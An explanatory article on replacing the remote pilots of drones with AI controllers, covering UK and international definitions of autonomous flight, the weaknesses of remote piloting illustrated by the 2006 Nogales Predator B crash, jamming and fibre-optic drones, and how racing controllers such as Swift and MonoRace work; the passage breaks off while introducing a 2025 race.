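# Replacing the Remote Pilot of a Drone with an AI System: Control, Accountability and the Risk to People Below

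## What a remote pilot does and when a flight counts as autonomous

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its ground equipment and the radio links between the two. The legal term is uncrewed aircraft system, or UAS. Most drones still have a remote pilot, a person on the ground who flies the drone or can intervene in its flight. AI systems are taking over that person's work, including steering, avoiding collisions and, in war, choosing what to strike. An AI controller is software that uses the drone's sensor data to decide its path or actions in flight, in place of a remote pilot.

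The change matters to people who never chose to be involved with drones. A failing drone can hit people below, and if no person was flying it, it isn't obvious who could have prevented the accident or who should answer for it. Answering these questions requires knowing what the remote pilot still does, since much of the job was automated years ago, and how to tell when the rest has been automated too.

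### The parts of a drone system

The annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, define a remotely piloted aircraft system as the aircraft, the pilot's station or stations, the command and control links, and any other components the design specifies. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives this definition alongside the British and American ones, all of which include the control equipment as well as the aircraft. The station can be a hand-held controller or a room full of screens. The links carry commands to the drone and send pictures and readings back, by radio, satellite or cable. The crew is the remote pilot and, in larger operations, the people who load and inspect the aircraft.

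The data link has strongly shaped the remote pilot's job. Alan Hobbs, whom the Law Commission quotes on remotely piloted aircraft, pointed out that an aircraft needing constant control inputs would be hard to fly over a satellite link and could not cope with an interruption. Virtually all remotely piloted aircraft therefore have some onboard automation, and the pilot becomes a supervisor. An AI controller may thus replace someone who already spent most of the flight monitoring the aircraft.

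In everyday speech a drone's "operator" is the person at the controls, but in aviation law it is whoever manages the aircraft, usually a company, an agency or a military unit. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from the standards organisation ASTM, reserves the word for the entity with authority to start, conduct and end flights, and warns against using it for the pilot. The term "operating organisation" avoids the confusion.

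### The pilot's work, function by function

Software now does almost all the work of keeping the aircraft stable. The pilot of a small drone uses the controller's stick only to indicate a direction, and the flight computer works out the motor speeds and corrects for gusts. The pilot of a crewed aircraft can switch off some of this help, such as the autopilot, in flight.

Navigation has been automated nearly as far. Airliners once carried a navigator, but technology made the job obsolete. A drone's autopilot can follow a stored route without help, but a person still chooses the route and keeps the flight within its permitted limits. UK rules also require the pilot to keep the drone away from places where emergency services are working, unless those services have given permission. If a fire starts after the route is stored, a person or system has to notice it and change the route.

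Avoiding other aircraft is harder to hand over. Airliners carry equipment that detects a converging aircraft and advises the pilot on a manoeuvre. The pilot flies the manoeuvre and, under the UK rules of the air, remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. A remote pilot has a worse view of the situation than a pilot on board, and the crews of other aircraft may struggle to spot a small drone. Some drones therefore carry systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, but the same poor visibility makes it more worrying if those systems don't work well.

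Software does the routine part of handling failures. It monitors the aircraft's systems, which was once the flight engineer's job on airliners, and on some drones it begins a default landing when the sensors show that the drone can no longer fly safely. But it can only handle faults that its designers foresaw. According to ASTM, today's automation generally does fairly simple tasks that require little perception or judgement, so the pilot has to deal with an unforeseen fault or two faults at once.

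The pilot also decides whether a flight should start or continue. Before take-off, the pilot must be satisfied that the drone is fit to fly. Once it is in the air, the pilot must break off the flight if continuing could endanger other aircraft, people, animals or property. Sometimes the safe course is to break a rule, for instance by landing where landing is forbidden. In the United States, only the pilot in command, not the operating organisation, may depart from the rules in an in-flight emergency, and the pilot may have to explain the decision afterwards.

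ASTM uses this point to separate control authority, the power to move the aircraft, from command authority, the power to decide what the flight should do. Software can take over all control authority without changing who holds command authority. It is less clear whether software can take over command authority too. ASTM raises the possibility that an organisation could write its rule-breaking manoeuvres in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. But someone would then have made the decision months earlier, without seeing the emergency. This may be good enough for emergencies that resemble each other, but it doesn't help with one that nobody imagined.

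Operating an armed drone also involves deciding whether to release a weapon, and at what. Civil aviation law has no equivalent decision. It defines a remote pilot by the power to change the aircraft's course, which a person could keep while software picks the target. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that armed forces have already used AI-controlled drones with lethal intent, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widespread in combat. These statements don't establish how often a person still confirms the target before an AI-controlled drone attacks.

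### Automatic, supervised and autonomous flight

In automatic flight, the drone follows a fixed plan, such as a list of points on a map. In supervised flight, software flies the drone and a person can override it. In autonomous flight, no person can intervene.

These categories describe both how the software determines the path and whether anyone can stop the flight, though people often treat them as steps on a single scale of software sophistication. A drone with an advanced AI controller is in supervised flight if it has a working override. A crude drone that follows a fixed list of points with no data link is in autonomous flight, even though its path is entirely preset.

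The second example sounds odd because many specialists use "autonomous" for a capability. In 2022 guidance, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reserved the word for a drone that can do everything for itself: follow its route, talk to air traffic controllers, recover from faults, and fly at least as safely as a system with continuous human involvement. The CAA knew of no such drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went further in 2023 and described autonomy as a system's ability to change its own goal, or the range of conditions it was meant for, without human oversight. Both definitions are useful to engineers, but they don't show whether a person could have stopped a particular drone on a particular flight, which is usually what an accident investigator or a court will want to know.

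### The Law Commission's test

Under UK law, a flight has a remote pilot if a responsible person can intervene in it, and is autonomous only if there is no such person. In May 2026 the Law Commission recommended keeping this test. The legal definition of a remote pilot covers someone who works the controls by hand and someone who monitors an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time". In the summary of its final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Commission observes that this sets a low threshold for remote piloting and a high bar for autonomy.

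The word "responsible" matters in that test because a hacker who seizes a drone can also change its course. The Commission deals with that possibility under the law of hijacking.

Some companies expect future staff to oversee many aircraft at once and rarely control any of them directly. The Law Commission considered creating a new legal role for these people, the "flight supervisor", but rejected it because it found the role too hard to distinguish from a remote pilot and thought the existing role sufficient. Keeping one role also fits the rest of drone law and the Chicago Convention, and there is not yet enough practical experience to define a supervisor for every kind of operation. In its 2024 paper, the Commission had argued that any point chosen on the spectrum of control would be arbitrary. Most consultation respondents supported keeping the existing definition of a remote pilot. The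 government's interim response is due within six months of publication and its full response within a year.

The argument about arbitrariness seems right, because whether someone is able to intervene is close to a yes-or-no question, while their "degree of control" would be open to dispute after every crash. But the test doesn't depend on how likely the person was to intervene. In 2024 the Law Commission read the definition as not requiring continual or active monitoring. On that reading, someone who looks at the screen only when an alarm sounds is still the remote pilot, though the Commission conceded that calling such a person a pilot might mislead the public.

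The EU's definition is nearly the same, because the UK copied it. An operation is autonomous if the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Read literally, this assumes that there is a remote pilot who cannot intervene, so it does not properly describe a flight with no pilot. The Law Commission's version also covers flights with no remote pilot. Canadian rules instead define a system as autonomous if its makers did not design it to let a pilot intervene in managing the flight.

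### Scales that grade each function

Engineers mostly prefer to grade autonomy on a scale rather than divide flights into autonomous and non-autonomous. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) traces levels of autonomy back to Sheridan and colleagues, and notes that each task can have its own level. JARUS, a group of regulatory experts from 63 countries, published a prominent scale for drones in 2023. It grades individual functions, such as collision avoidance. The last column of the table applies the UK definition to an imagined flight in which every function is at the same level.

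| JARUS level | Who does what | Who is in control, for JARUS | Status of the flight in UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | The person does everything | Person | Remotely piloted |
| 1, assisted operation | Software supplies information | Person | Remotely piloted |
| 2, task reduction | Software takes on part of the work, for example by advising a manoeuvre | Person | Remotely piloted |
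| 3, supervised automation | Software performs the function; the person monitors and intervenes as needed | Software | Remotely piloted |
| 4, manage by exception | Software performs the function and raises an alert; the person need not watch | Software | Remotely piloted |
| 5, full automation | Software performs the function; the person cannot intervene in real time | Software | Autonomous |

JARUS puts software in control from level 3, but under UK law a flight has a remote pilot until level 5. At levels 3 and 4, the range of supervised flight, the law therefore holds a person responsible for a flight that, in engineering terms, the software controls. Level 4 is the more uncomfortable of the two because that person has a pilot's responsibility but no obligation to watch the flight.

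Real drones combine different levels of autonomy. One might have level 5 collision avoidance, because no person could react in time, and level 3 navigation. The scale describes such a drone well, but it can't be used to decide whether the flight as a whole has a pilot, so the Law Commission thought the levels would be difficult to write into legislation.

EASA has its own scale for AI in aviation, and the top level separates decisions that a person can override from those that nobody can override. In 2023, the agency did not expect fully autonomous flight until after 2050, but that forecast depends on its strict definition of autonomy. UK law already allows drone operations that are autonomous in the legal sense, provided that the operating organisation obtains permission.

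### Three cases

A hobbyist is filming a lake when the drone's battery runs low and its software starts flying it home. The hobbyist can still cancel the return and steer somewhere else, so the flight is supervised and the hobbyist is its remote pilot. The distinction matters because UK law does not allow autonomous operations in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior permission. If an automatic return counted as autonomy, ordinary hobbyists would break the law whenever a low battery triggered one.

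The delivery drone's remote pilot is harder to identify if the company has several staff in a control room and one of them is watching the drone. In 2023, Boeing and Wisk, an air-taxi developer, described a similar room for small passenger aircraft. Fleet managers would do the scheduling, and "multi-vehicle supervisors" would each watch several aircraft with the authority to override them. The companies said that these supervisors would not be remote pilots. The Law Commission disagreed, because a supervisor who can override the aircraft meets the definition. By the same reasoning, the employee watching the delivery drone is its remote pilot, but a colleague who only books the flights is not.

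If any of six people in the room could take over any drone, the Commission's reference to a responsible person suggests that each drone's pilot is whoever has been assigned to it. If the ability to take over were enough, every drone would have six pilots. Identifying the pilot by assignment works only if the company keeps track of who has which drone from minute to minute, including at shift changes.

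When the data link fails, the drone follows a pre-programmed procedure, often a return to its starting point. Both the failure and the procedure are called lost link. Under the official guidance, such an emergency procedure does not make the operation autonomous, even though nobody can intervene while the link is down and the flight would meet the definition if read literally. The Law Commission adds that the definition appears to apply to whole operations, not to phases of a flight. The remote pilot keeps that role despite having no control over the aircraft. The Canadian wording leads to the same result more directly, because it depends on how the drone was designed, which a broken link doesn't change.

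That answer depends on the drone doing something simple and fixed in advance. If an AI controller instead responded to the lost link by picking a new route and finishing the delivery, this could hardly be called an emergency procedure. On EASA's scale, it would fall among the decisions that nobody can override, for which the agency's own example is software that keeps a flight safe after human oversight is lost. UK drone law does not address flights that switch between remotely piloted and autonomous phases. In 2026 the Law Commission found too little information to recommend a general rule permitting them. If the government permits them, the Commission wants the rules to state the conditions for a switch and who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

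## The weak points of flying from a distance

An AI controller would replace a remote pilot who watches the flight through a camera and steers over a data link that can lag, freeze or fail. Some weaknesses of this arrangement come from distance itself, and training can't remove them. Others come from badly designed equipment or careless working practices, which the organisation flying the drone could fix while keeping the pilot. Only the first kind directly supports moving the decisions on board.

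### Signal delay

A remote pilot always sees the recent past. The drone's camera captures a picture, a computer compresses it, the data link carries it to the ground and a screen displays it. The pilot reacts, and the command then makes the return journey. The distance that the drone flies in the meantime is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 60 metres a second (216 km/h), with a total delay of 1.2 seconds:

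60 m/s × 1.2 s = 72 m

After an obstacle comes into view, the drone flies 72 metres in the 1.2 seconds before any command takes effect, even if the pilot responds instantly. If the pilot needs one more second to recognise the obstacle and move the stick, the drone flies another 60 metres. If the obstacle is an aircraft approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap closes at 120 metres a second and shrinks by 264 metres in those 2.2 seconds.

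With some satellite links, physics sets a minimum delay. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 km. A picture sent from the drone to the pilot through the satellite travels at least 71,600 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the command takes the same time to go back. The round trip accounts for almost half a second of the 1.2 seconds in the example. The rest would come from compressing video and passing data through networks, which engineers can speed up. They can also use lower satellites, or a direct radio link when the drone is close enough.

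Delay also makes it easy to overcorrect. The pilot banks the drone, sees no response and banks further, and then both commands take effect. This is one reason remote pilots leave small corrections to the autopilot. The Predator B, a patrol drone with a 20-metre wingspan, had a backup satellite link that the pilot could use only while the autopilot was holding altitude, airspeed and heading, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the official account of a 2006 crash. Delay matters little in this kind of flying until the pilot has to respond to something unexpected within a second or two.

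### Missing sights, sounds and motion

Pilots on board learn a lot from hearing the engine change pitch, smelling smoke and feeling the aircraft shake. Alan Hobbs, whose human-factors research the Law Commission quoted on automation, told Marchbank in *The unseen hand* that a remote pilot may not know the drone is flying through turbulence, heavy rain or hail. Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer and chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, gave the example of a dive, which a pilot on board can recognise from the sound of rushing air. He said designers compensate for the missing cues with automation, which pilots then rely on more.

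A camera is a weak substitute for a window because the pilot can be wrong about where it is pointing. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), describes a Predator B flight for CBP in November 2006. A console froze during the flight, and the pilot ordered the drone home. During the landing, a fault in the camera's interface changed the view, and the pilot steered off the side of the runway. The drone had only minor damage.

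Better equipment could restore some of the sensations a remote pilot lacks. For example, a microphone could transmit engine noise, and a vibration sensor could transmit buffeting. But every added signal uses bandwidth on the data link and arrives with the same delay as the pictures.

### Boredom and shift changes

A Predator B can stay in the air for more than 30 hours, and for most of that time very little happens. Hobbs told Marchbank that people are poor at monitoring automation when they have little else to do, and that a sudden emergency can startle them. He suggested that comfortable chairs and subdued lighting might be wrong for a control room because they encourage sleepiness. A pilot watching many aircraft can instead be overloaded.

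Automation can also leave pilots unsure what the aircraft will do next. Kurt Carraway, a former instructor on the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, described this problem at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018). He said a pilot who doesn't understand the aircraft's logic will struggle to predict its behaviour after a failure, so his unit spent much more time teaching that logic than teaching landings, which the aircraft did by itself.

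At a shift change, a remote pilot can hand the aircraft to a colleague on another continent and go home while it is still in the air. The colleague takes over a flight with settings and faults that built up over hours, and has to learn about them from a briefing. Hobbs also pointed out that managers can walk into a ground station and interrupt. He proposed applying the airlines' "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions at critical times, to crew transfers.

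These are expert judgements and don't establish how often boredom or a poor handover leads to a crash. Handovers also let a rested pilot replace a tired one mid-flight. Most of the remedies are cheap compared with developing an AI controller.

### What a drone does on lost link

A data link can fail because a hill blocks the radio signal, because equipment breaks or because someone jams it. The NTSB letter sets out the procedure for CBP's Predator B, and the accident summary adds details:

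1. Before the flight, the crew loads a lost-link route into the drone, including an initial heading and altitude.
2. When the drone stops receiving commands, its autopilot switches to the stored route.
3. The drone heads for the stored altitude. On the night of the 2006 crash this was 15,000 feet. Height helps because hills are less likely to block the signal.
4. The drone flies a loop through a series of stored points while the crew tries to restore the link.
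5. If the link returns, the pilot takes over again. If it doesn't, the drone keeps circling until it runs out of fuel and crashes somewhere along the route, because it could not land without the link.

Other drones have a different last step. A Global Hawk's stored procedure, for example, brings it back to base.

From step 2 onwards the pilot cannot control the drone, whatever the law calls the flight. If a helicopter crosses the loop, nobody can move the drone out of its way. Drones with remote pilots already fly without human control whenever the link drops, using software far simpler than an AI controller. An AI controller that could detect and avoid the helicopter would improve this part of the flight, even if a person did better while the link was working.

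The safety of a lost-link flight also depends on decisions people made before the link failed. The NTSB found that CBP had no standard method for choosing its routes and had not done enough to keep them away from populated areas. Its pilots didn't know which way the drone would first turn. One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at take-off but didn't raise it when the drone moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the drone could have dropped out of the airspace reserved for it. CBP also changed some routes without telling air traffic control.

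A partial failure can be harder to handle than a complete one. In August 2021 a US Air Force Global Hawk had been flying for 14 hours when its ground workstation froze. The pilot did not cut the link, so the drone did not start its stored procedure for flying without a pilot. It arrived at its base in North Dakota too high to land, tried to abandon the approach, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators, whose findings Marchbank reports, concluded that the drone would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

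### The Nogales crash

The best-documented case in which these weaknesses combined is the loss of a CBP Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. The drone was patrolling the Mexican border at night. Employees of its manufacturer, General Atomics, were flying it from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, control could be transferred to the camera console.

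Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the drone.

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

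The camera operator usually left their console's lever in the middle, so a pilot who moved to that console had to push the lever forward before transferring control. Otherwise the transfer would stop the engine, and the only safeguard was a line in a checklist.

A logbook recorded nine console freezes in three months, two of them before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff treated the freezes as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. That evening the pilot's console would not connect to the drone, so a technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Staff said they had very few spare parts. The NTSB warned that such a swap may move an unsolved fault to the backup.

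The accident pilot had flown from 19:00 to 21:00 and took over again at 03:00, after what he called a normal briefing. Soon a screen on his console went blank and then came back frozen. He moved to the camera console and transferred control without using the checklist. He later told investigators he had been in a hurry. The lever on that console was in the middle position, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

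The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but not why. A pilot on board would probably have heard the engine stop. The camera console's main display wasn't showing engine data, because camera operators don't use that data. Another display listed warnings without ranking them by urgency, and the system used the same tone for every fault. The pilot thought the second console had frozen too, but the recorded data later showed it was working.

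He and the technician then cut the link so that the drone would fly its lost-link route while they looked for the problem. The route required a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without an engine. To save battery power, the drone had already shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. An instructor arrived from another building and spotted the misplaced lever, but by then the drone had sunk behind the mountains, out of radio range. It crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

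The instructor should have been in the room throughout, because CBP had approved the pilot only on that condition. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training record listed the in-flight handover exercise as not done.

NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the official probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor. It lists the unresolved freezes, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak supervision by CBP as contributing factors. The Board made 22 recommendations, two of which imply different roles for the pilot. One was to keep a backup pilot, or someone equally useful, readily available. The other was to find a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight, perhaps automatically.

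Nogales is weak evidence for removing the pilot. A simple lock that blocked the transfer while the levers were in different positions would have prevented the crash, and a redesign proposed afterwards included one. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone had stopped after a switch between operating positions, and its crew restarted it. The NTSB thought the Nogales pilot should have been able to restart his engine too if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. An AI controller on board would not have needed a second console, so it could not have made this mistake, but it would still have needed a way to diagnose engine failures with other causes.

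### Accident and loss figures

The MQ-9 Reaper, the US military's version of the Predator B, gives some idea of how often large drones are lost. Accidents destroyed an average of nearly 4.6 a year from fiscal year 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. Defence Industry Europe's more recent *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* estimates that three or four a year are lost to accidents, weather and communications failures. That would be about 2% of the roughly 185 Reapers that the Air Force and Marine Corps had at the start of 2026.

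The Air Force also counts "Class A" accidents, which destroy an aircraft, cost at least $2.5 million, or kill or permanently disable someone. It recorded nine involving drones in 2023, and three in 2025 up to 5 August. These are totals for all types of drone, and a lower total may only mean that the drones flew less. A fair comparison with crewed aircraft or AI controllers would need accident rates per flight hour.

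Accidents are hard to divide into human error and equipment failure because some involve both. The Nogales crash and the 2021 Global Hawk crash each began with a frozen workstation and became unrecoverable after something the pilot did or failed to do. An investigator could classify both as equipment failure by counting the first fault, or as human error by counting the last missed chance to prevent the crash. A high percentage for human error may therefore partly reflect how often people had to recover from equipment failures.

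Other losses have little to do with the pilot. In December 2024 a Reaper's propeller came loose over the Mediterranean, and no controller, human or AI, could have restored the thrust. The crew worked through checklists for 16 minutes as the drone descended, then brought it down in the sea.

War has made accidents a small share of Reaper losses. The US military lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran between late February and mid-August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Reapers are easy targets because they fly slowly and often low, and an AI controller would do little to change that. But one official told the newspaper that some of the 45 had crashed after their communications link failed, without saying how many. An AI controller might have saved some of those.

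A crash that follows a lost link may have another cause. On 15 September 2026, a satellite-controlled Japanese Global Hawk had a communication failure at 12:55 and vanished from radar three minutes later. Jiji Press's *Japan's ASDF Confims Crash of Missing Global Hawk Drone* reports that the air force was setting up an investigation committee. The communication failure may have led to the crash, or a fault on the aircraft may have caused both.

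### Jamming and fibre-optic drones

An enemy can cause lost link deliberately by jamming, which means flooding the drone's radio frequencies with noise so that commands no longer get through. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how both sides in Ukraine use electronic warfare against drones. A common argument for AI controllers is that if the enemy can always cut the link, an army has to let software finish the flight or lose the drone.

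Fibre-optic drones have a remote pilot but no radio signal to jam, so a person can steer until the end. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures as light. This also removes almost all of the transmission delay, since light crosses 30 km of fibre in less than a thousandth of a second. In November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, reported that Russian forces were flying more Molniya drones by cable and that electronic warfare could not disable them (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

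Armies now use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. They make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The share may differ in other forces. But UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which relays a Financial Times report, cites a forecast that drone makers could need 146 million km of fibre in 2026, enough for about 4.9 million reels of 30 km each. For the same year, Ukraine and Russia together planned to build at least 6.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through the onboard camera.

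One limit of the cable is its price. High-quality fibre rose from about $4 a kilometre in the spring of 2026 to nearly $30, and the fibre for one drone with a 30 km range can cost nearly $1,000, according to UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material*. Some manufacturers were therefore turning to Starlink satellite internet terminals, which cost about $300 each. Unlike the cable, Starlink's wireless link can be jammed, but it still lets a person control the drone.

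Range is the other limit. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company sells reels of fibre up to 100 km long in Russia. At $30 a kilometre, that much fibre would cost $3,000, and the sale of such a reel doesn't prove that a drone can carry it and still do its job. The cable can also snag or break, which leaves the drone without a link to its pilot.

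An army can keep the pilot of a short-range drone despite jamming. Depending on cost and distance, it can use a fibre-optic cable, a radio link that is harder to jam, or software that takes over steering when the link is jammed. The case for replacing the pilot is stronger for a Reaper hundreds of kilometres from its base, where a cable is impractical. A delivery drone can't trail a cable across a town either, but it is less likely to be jammed deliberately. If ordinary interference cuts its link, a well-planned route to a safe landing place may be enough.

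## How an AI controller flies and how it compares with human pilots

An AI controller on board a drone can keep steering when the data link is slow or broken. Whether it flies as well as the person it replaces depends on the task. AI controllers have beaten world champions at drone racing, but flying fast around a familiar track is a small part of a remote pilot's job.

### The control loop

The controller repeats a cycle of measuring, deciding and acting many times a second. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *UAVs Meet Agentic AI*, divide this work into layers and write each one as a function. With words in place of most of the symbols, the functions are:

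scene description = Φ(sensor data)

action = π(goal, scene description)

motor commands = Γ(action, state of the drone)

The function Φ picks out what matters in the sensor data, such as a patch of diseased crop. The function π, called the policy, chooses what to do about it. The function Γ turns that choice into motor commands that suit the drone's current position, speed and orientation. The whole calculation has to finish before the scene changes much. Sapkota and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as an example limit, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers two metres.

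MonoRace, a racing controller from Delft University of Technology, shows what the loop looks like in practice. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe these steps:

1. **Sensing.** One camera takes 90 pictures a second. An inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses motion, supplies 1,000 readings of acceleration and 2,000 of rotation every second.
2. **Recognising objects.** The software crops each picture around the spot where it expects the next gates. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, and another program finds the gate's corners.
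3. **Estimating position.** The software holds a map of the gates and their size, so it can calculate where the camera must be for the corners to appear where they do. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements according to how uncertain each one is, merges the result with the inertial readings.
4. **Planning and commanding the motors.** A small neural network takes the estimated state and sends commands straight to the motors, 500 times a second.

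The network issues five or six motor commands for every picture, and between pictures the software uses inertial readings to update its estimate of the drone's position. Small errors in these readings add up, and the software corrects the estimate each time it sees a gate. It also uses the estimate to decide which part of the next picture to examine, so a bad estimate can make it miss the gate that would have corrected the error.

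MonoRace has no separate planning step. More traditional controllers first calculate a path and then try to follow it, which takes far more computing time.

### Rules, learned policies and general-purpose models

The decisions in this loop can come from hand-written rules, a learned policy or a general-purpose model. A hand-written rule states a condition and a response, such as flying home when the battery falls below 20%. A learned policy is a neural network trained on one task. A general-purpose model is a much larger network, like those behind chatbots, that can respond to an instruction such as "inspect solar panels for damage".

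These kinds of software differ greatly in size. MonoRace's policy runs on the drone's ordinary flight-control chip and has three layers of 64 neurons, or roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas general-purpose models have billions. In November 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, assessed the use of general-purpose models on military drones. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that the larger models are too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks.

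| Type of software | Speed | Computing needs | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Fast enough for routine flight control | An ordinary flight-control chip | Engineers can read each rule and trace its effect |
| Learned policy | Up to hundreds of commands a second | A flight-control chip for the policy, often a small graphics processor for the pictures | Engineers have to infer the behaviour from tests |
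| General-purpose model | Too slow for many fast tasks | A heavy, power-hungry chip or a link to outside computers | Reliability in changing conditions is unproven |

Most AI controllers are mixtures. MonoRace learned to recognise gates and to steer, but people wrote the geometry and the filter in between.

Predictability matters most to companies that need a regulator's approval. Reliable Robotics, an American company fitting an autonomous flight system to a Cessna cargo plane, avoids AI because it would complicate certification, according to a BBC report relayed by the Romanian news site Digi24. An engineer can trace a written rule to a safety requirement and test it at its limits, but a neural network that performs well in two similar situations may still perform badly in a third.

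A crop-spraying aircraft from the Californian company Pyka shows how much useful flying is possible without a learned policy. Engineers mark the area to spray on a computer, and the software plans a route around obstacles that people have already mapped, such as power lines. The aircraft, which has a wingspan of 11.5 metres and carries up to 300 litres, takes off and sprays by itself. When the tank runs low, it lands for a refill, then resumes where it stopped. Written rules could handle each of these steps, though Pyka may use learned software elsewhere in the aircraft.

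They could do so because people have removed most of the surprises. The field is empty, the obstacles are mapped, and the US approval covers only a narrowly defined agricultural setting, with an operator on the ground and a visual observer. A Pyka engineer told the BBC that the aircraft can fly lower than a human pilot could, so less of the chemical drifts away. The American association of agricultural pilots counters that crewed aircraft cover much more ground in less time.

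### Training in simulation

Rules suit Pyka's task because engineers can say in advance what the aircraft should do. It is much harder to write down how to take a racing drone through a tight turn at the limit of its motors. Racing teams therefore use reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The total it tries to maximise is:

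R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one moment, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because later rewards still count, training can favor a policy that enters a turn more slowly if that leads to a faster exit.

Swift, a racing controller from the University of Zurich and Intel, earned its reward mainly by making progress towards the next gate. It also earned reward for keeping that gate in the camera's view, because seeing the gate improves the position estimate (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

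The policy is trained in simulation because it crashes constantly at first. Guido de Croon, one of MonoRace's developers, spoke of millions of tries in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. His team's simulator was very fast because it modelled only the physics and gave the policy the drone's state directly, without producing images.

A policy that flies perfectly in simulation can still crash a real drone, because the simulator's equations only approximate how real air behaves and a real controller has to work with an imperfect estimate of its position. To measure these errors, Swift's developers flew a real drone around the track while a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras that tracks an object precisely, recorded its true position. This showed them how the drone's movements differed from the simulation and how far off its own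 position estimates were. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.

MonoRace instead varied the simulated drone's properties at random during training, including its drag and motor response, often by 40% or 50%. A policy that can fly all of these simulated versions has a good chance of flying the real drone. The drone finished its fastest run even though some measured forces went beyond the 30% variation that the team used in its later tests.

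The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it didn't model the position errors that came from the camera. This matters outside racing too, because a company that wants to show its AI controller is safe will be tempted to rely on millions of simulated flights, which can leave out the faults that cause real crashes.

### The Swift races

In 2022, Swift became the first AI controller to beat champion drone racers in head-to-head races. It used only its onboard camera, inertial sensors and computer. Earlier successes had relied on outside help. In time trials that June, a policy described in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) beat three champions, but a motion-capture system gave it near-perfect information about its position. Kaufmann and colleagues considered such comparisons unfair because human pilots have only the picture from the drone.

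Swift raced against the same three champions: Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper. They had a week to practise on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. The first drone to complete three laps won.

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. That is close to even, since tossing a coin for each race would give Swift 15 or more wins about one time in five. Its speed was more impressive, since its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second.

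Swift lost ten races: four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. The human pilots could slow down to protect a lead, but Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as fast when it was winning.

Part of Swift's advantage came from being on board the drone. It took 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. At 22 metres a second, roughly the top speed on the track, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also had inertial sensors to measure the drone's motion, which a remote pilot cannot feel. The pilots had the advantage of faster cameras, which took 120 pictures a second compared with Swift's 30.

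### Human pilots against AI in 2025 and 2026

Swift's developers had trained it with recordings from the track where it would race. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed that advantage. The organisers supplied the AI teams' drones, allowed one camera per drone and banned external tracking. The indoor track had 11 gates, and each race lasted two laps.

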